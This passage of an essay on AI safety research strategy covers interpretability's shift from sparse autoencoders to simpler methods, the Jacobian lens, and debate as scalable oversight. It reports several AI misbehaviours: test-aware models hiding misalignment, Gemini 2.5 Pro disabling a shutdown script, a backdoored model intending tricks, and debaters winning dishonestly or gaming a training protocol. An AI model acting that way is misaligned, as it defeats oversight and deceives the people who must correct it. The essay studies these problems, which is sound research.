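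Other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when they used sparse autoencoders to make a model forget something or to change its behaviour. Smith and colleagues thought no single failure was decisive. They were more worried by how hard it was to find tasks where the method outperformed others, given that it was supposed to be a big step forward. They decided to work on other things for the time being and speculated that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders, though they still expected the method to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

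### Whether it was a fair test

Marks doubts that the harmful-prompt test reveals much about sparse autoencoders. He argues that even an autoencoder that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not beat a linear probe, because the probe is trained on labelled examples of what the researcher wants to find. Interpretability should help most when no such examples exist. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's answers reflect what it believes or what people want to hear. If both would lead to the same answers in all her examples, labels can't separate them, but she may be able to see the difference inside the model.

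Another participant asked Marks whether this would often happen in practice if people put as much work into collecting examples as into interpretability. Nanda replied that people want to detect harmful intent, so it still counts against autoencoders if they miss it and probes find it. He added that this one test was only part of why he changed his mind.

A simple calculation shows why they could see the same results and disagree. Suppose the team started 50% confident that autoencoders were a major advance. If a major advance would beat simple methods on 60% of such tests, and a minor one on 10%, three independent failures would lower the team's confidence to 8%. If Marks is right that the tests suit autoencoders badly, even a major advance might beat simple methods on only 30% of them, and the same three failures would lower the team's confidence only to 32%. The failures may also have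 had a common cause, in which case they are weaker evidence.

At 8%, the team should clearly leave, according to the stopping calculation. At 32%, the answer depends on their alternatives, and they had a good one in linear probes, which took few resources and already worked. So the decision looks reasonable at either figure, at least for a team that wanted useful tools soon.

The team would probably have left earlier if it had followed the rules. Steinhardt advises starting with whatever is most informative for the time it takes, and the detection test needed only a trained autoencoder and a few thousand prompts. The team now says it made "significant tactical errors" by measuring reconstruction instead. Reconstruction could improve whether or not the directions matched real concepts, just as a doomed proof strategy can still produce lemmas. In Lakatos's terms, the team's expectation about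 unfamiliar prompts was a new prediction that failed.

The people who cut back the work were among those who had done most to develop it. Smith and colleagues' team had released Gemma Scope, a large set of autoencoders for other researchers to use. The team kept trying to learn what goes on inside AI models and changed only its approach. Its members' ability can hardly have changed much in a year, so the new results came from a different choice of test.

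### The pragmatic turn

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team turned this experience into general advice. It had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now recommended that researchers first choose a proxy task, one that can be measured on today's models and should show progress towards a real safety goal, and then try the simplest methods first.

The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When a group led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of approach, Nanda (2025) pointed out that this simple technique had worked better than more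 complex ones. Sparse autoencoders, which some people had hoped would find cleaner directions, did not beat it.

In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown, so they didn't need to look inside the model. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

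Scores on proxy tasks can be misleading, like other scores in AI safety. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". But proxy tasks still make it easier to notice when a method isn't working.

The advice includes a stopping rule. The team aims to get good evidence within two weeks on whether a direction is working, and to drop it if there is none. It advises researchers who want to continue to set only one more time limit. The team thinks many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas. Lucas and Nordgren found the opposite error in creative tasks lasting a few minutes. Both could be right, since people may underestimate the ideas they would have in another ten minutes but overestimate what they would achieve in another ten months on a failing project. The team bases its advice on its own experience and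 doesn't compare researchers who followed the rule with those who didn't.

### The defence of full understanding

Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". Several people objected that it was too soon to conclude this.

A critic commenting on the team's post argued that scientists can rarely predict what a fundamental discovery will be good for. Newton and Darwin could not have known how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and might never have made their discoveries if they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years. This is a serious objection to judging basic research by near-term tasks, although the examples may reflect survivorship bias.

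*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 post, argues more specifically that looking inside a model takes more effort than studying its behaviour from outside. If researchers have to beat the outside methods on every task, only work that passes that test will survive, even if it explains very little. The post concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding how models work or to improving task scores.

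The DeepMind team concedes much of this. Its members disagree about how much open-ended research the field needs, but they agree that some people should do it. They think too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. Kitcher similarly argued for dividing a field between approaches, but the team and its critics disagree about which approach has too few people.

Lindsey's group works somewhat differently from Nanda's. They start with an interesting question, explore until they understand what is going on, and use a measurable task mainly to check the result at the end. The DeepMind team considers them unusually successful at this but doubts that most researchers could safely copy this approach.

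### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) provided evidence that both sides could cite. Gurnee and colleagues started from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once, and asked whether language models do something similar.

Their new tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. To find the directions, they calculate how a small change at one layer of the model affects its final layer, and average the result over positions in the text and over 1,000 texts:

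*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

Here *h* stands for the activations. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text. To read a set of activations, they multiply it by *J* and then apply the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output.

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens's list of words included "halfway" and "done", although neither was in the prompt or the answer. In safety tests the list sometimes included "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

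These words seem to matter to the model's reasoning. Anthropic reports that when the researchers blocked this part of Claude's activity, Claude could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more complex abilities.

People who favour basic research can say that a question about how models are organised led to a useful tool, and that a two-week limit might have prevented this. But Gurnee and colleagues also did what the pragmatic team recommends by trying the lens on safety tests. They didn't attempt a complete account of the model, and most of its activity lies outside the part the lens reads. They say the lens captures even that part only approximately and incompletely, partly because it covers only concepts that fit in a single vocabulary item. The lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers.

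The lens also keeps part of the idea behind sparse autoencoders. Gurnee and colleagues still describe activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set, but each direction now has a word attached, so nobody has to guess what it means. Other researchers can check the method on downloadable models, and Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one.

### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

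Debate is an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information.

A weak judge might be enough because a debate can narrow a large disagreement to a small one. Suppose one system claims to know the result of a million-step calculation. It states the result at the halfway point, and its opponent chooses the half that contains the mistake. They divide that half again and continue. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

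Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with modest computing power could in principle settle a very wide range of problems this way. But they assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power, so the opponent would always know which half to choose.

Two years later, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop several of them. One was to make an ambiguous claim and later choose whichever meaning helped. With AI debaters, the new rules would let the opponent ask a copy of the system, saved when it made the claim, what it had meant. The copy would not know how the debate had gone since.

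They had no answer to obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factorised. A fast test shows that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who says it has none can pick a number *X* and make two claims, that there is no prime factor below *X* and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but she can't tell which without information about the factors that nobody knows how to work out.

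The judge can't reject every long argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments about physics, and each already had about 30 claims. If such an argument had 60 claims and a judge was independently 99% sure of each one, she would be only 55% sure of the conclusion. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

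They concluded that debate could be trusted only when an argument was small enough, or had enough redundant support, for random checks to reveal whether it was wrong. They believed many important decisions have no such argument.

### An estimator instead of a critic

In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published one way around the problem, called doubly-efficient debate, which drops the repeated division of claims. The debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, so mistakes can't be hidden. An honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power. But for a large piece of software, this would mean documenting why every part works, and debate was attractive because it seemed to avoid that.

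Their next version went back to dividing claims and changed what the opponent has to do. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find the mistake. It only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. A round then goes as follows:

1. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
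2. The prover breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives new probabilities for those.
3. The protocol works out what the new probabilities imply about the subclaim and compares this with the old probability.
4. The prover gains points if the old probability was wrong in the direction it named, and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction. The estimator's score is the reverse.

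After the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities. Each round's score is

guess × (new value − old probability)

where the guess is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Later rounds count for more.

Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten subclaims and one is false, but neither it nor the estimator can identify which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and labels the 90% estimate too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, for an average of zero. Labeling the estimate too high also averages zero, so the prover gains nothing by hiding a mistake.

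An honest prover that knows all ten subclaims are true does better, because it gains 0.1 every time it says "too low". The scores therefore separate honest arguments from obfuscated ones, even though both may look the same to the judge.

### What the theorem proves and assumes

That gain can be too small to notice. If an argument depends on 1,000 subclaims all being true, the estimator can give each a 99.9% chance and the conclusion only 37%. An honest prover would then gain 0.001 points in a round, even though the estimator is badly wrong about the conclusion.

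Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a chance *ρε* of changing. Lower values of *ρ* mean greater stability. In training, the number of debates needed before the scores become informative grows as *ρ* to the power of the number of levels. With three subclaims at each of six levels, it would grow like this:

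| Structure of the argument | *ρ* | *ρ*⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| All three subclaims must be true | 3 | 729 |
| Two must be true, and exactly two are | 2 | 64 |
| Two must be true, and all three are | 1.5 | about 11 |

The full argument has 729 claims at the lowest level. The protocol is hardly better than checking them at random if every subclaim is essential, but it can take far less work if the argument has more evidence than it needs.

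The theorem has two parts. An honest prover with a stable argument, who knows the answers to its own subclaims, can expect a score of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels. For any prover at all, there is an estimator that keeps the expected score below

P(correct) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

Here P(correct) is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and *η* is an error the estimator can reduce with more computation. A prover who is right on 60% of questions can therefore expect at most about 60% of the honest score. This half doesn't require stability, so if an honest prover has no stable argument, the protocol errs by rejecting a true claim.

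The computation the estimator needs limits this approach. In the proof, it grows as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, not whether ordinary training would find it. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimator against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice.

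The original theorem was also wrong. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given that the earlier ones were true, but the proof needed each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who had not worked on the first version, found and fixed the mistake. The corrected paper appeared in July 2026.

Barnes doubts that the result solves the problem she described. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, which summarizes the first version, she wrote that the protocol doesn't handle her original examples. She had never thought it hard to reject dishonest arguments, since a judge could reject everything suspicious. The hard part was accepting honest arguments in which every step matters, and the stability condition makes those difficult. She did call the technical work impressive.

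Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that they haven't shown how often stable arguments exist. They proved that enough independent evidence for a claim makes a stable argument possible. This is encouraging for empirical science but much less so for mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest. Irving also accepts that consistent human biases are a big problem, because the last round of a debate relies on human judgement.

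### Training two small models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train real language models with the prover-estimator protocol. They used two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with one billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge.

Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question. After every round Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to reduce its squared error,

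(truth − estimated probability)²

and after every five rounds they adjusted the prover to increase its score. They report that debate consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information.

Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, because ordinary training may not produce honest behaviour even when the rewards favour honesty in theory. This is a real gap in the theory, but a one-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about much larger ones. In a comparison run of 300 questions without training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, and those failures showed up as perfect scores.

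The experiment also differed from the theory in ways that could matter. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on the larger models' verdicts about subclaims, whereas the protocol rewards it for beating the prover. This should have made the estimator's job easier, but it means they tested a modified protocol. They also used the first version of the theory, before it was corrected. People can answer the experiment's questions by reading the passage, so the results provide little evidence about arguments too hard for the judge to follow.

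Irving said in 2025 that the debate experiments done since the original work had been too small in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would like experiments to use well-trained human judges and to test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats some alternative by a statistically significant margin.

### Why debate researchers stayed

Irving is the main link between the versions of debate. He was at OpenAI in 2018, and *Writeup*, the earlier report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, lists him among the four main researchers. He did his part of the 2025 work at the UK AI Security Institute. He persisted with both the problem and the general approach. He and his colleagues changed the rules repeatedly but kept the idea that two competing systems could help a weaker judge.

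Newcomers mattered too, and the repair of the theorem shows that people with strong mathematical training can contribute once someone has stated a problem precisely. The repair doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's worry that they will prove the wrong theorems, because Barnes objects that the theorem leaves out the hardest cases.

Timing may also have played a part. The proof relies on a 2021 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, which defines when estimated probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth. Barnes and Christiano couldn't have used it in 2020, though someone might have proved the same result another way.

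The DeepMind team changed course because its method kept performing worse than simpler ones. Barnes and Christiano learned more, because they found out why debate was failing. The reason they found, which is the kind Steinhardt recommends looking for, ruled out any protocol in which the honest side has to locate the mistake. The 2025 version of debate drops that requirement.

A strict two-week limit would have ended this work long before 2025, but the DeepMind team allows longer limits where feedback is slow and doesn't count trying a new approach to the same problem as giving up. In the stopping calculation, the discovery of obfuscated arguments favoured leaving, because it lowered the chance that debate would work. But Barnes and Christiano thought the same problem affected amplification, the closest alternative, in which people and AI systems also break hard questions into easier ones.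 Staying therefore made sense for a researcher whose alternatives shared the flaw.

Debate could also prove sound and still be only part of a solution. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list what else it would need, including good human judgements and some guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviours. Even with these, they claim, debate would be enough only where individual mistakes have low stakes.

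### Two unfinished cases

We can't use these two cases to rank talent, strategy, persistence and circumstance, because nobody has solved either problem and we don't yet know which decisions were right. The DeepMind team may look as if it gave up too soon if someone builds a much better autoencoder in 2028, and Irving's eight years may look like stubbornness if no one ever gets debate to work with large models.

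Each explanation also fits what has happened so far. The DeepMind researchers may have changed course because they had good taste, or because other groups happened to publish negative results at the same time. The debate theorists may have made progress because they were exceptionally able, because they stayed with the problem, or because complexity theorists had just developed the right tools. Neither team has a comparison group.

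The cases are also unusual because the researchers explained themselves in public. One commenter wrote that "most people pivot quietly" and thanked Nanda for writing about the change of direction.
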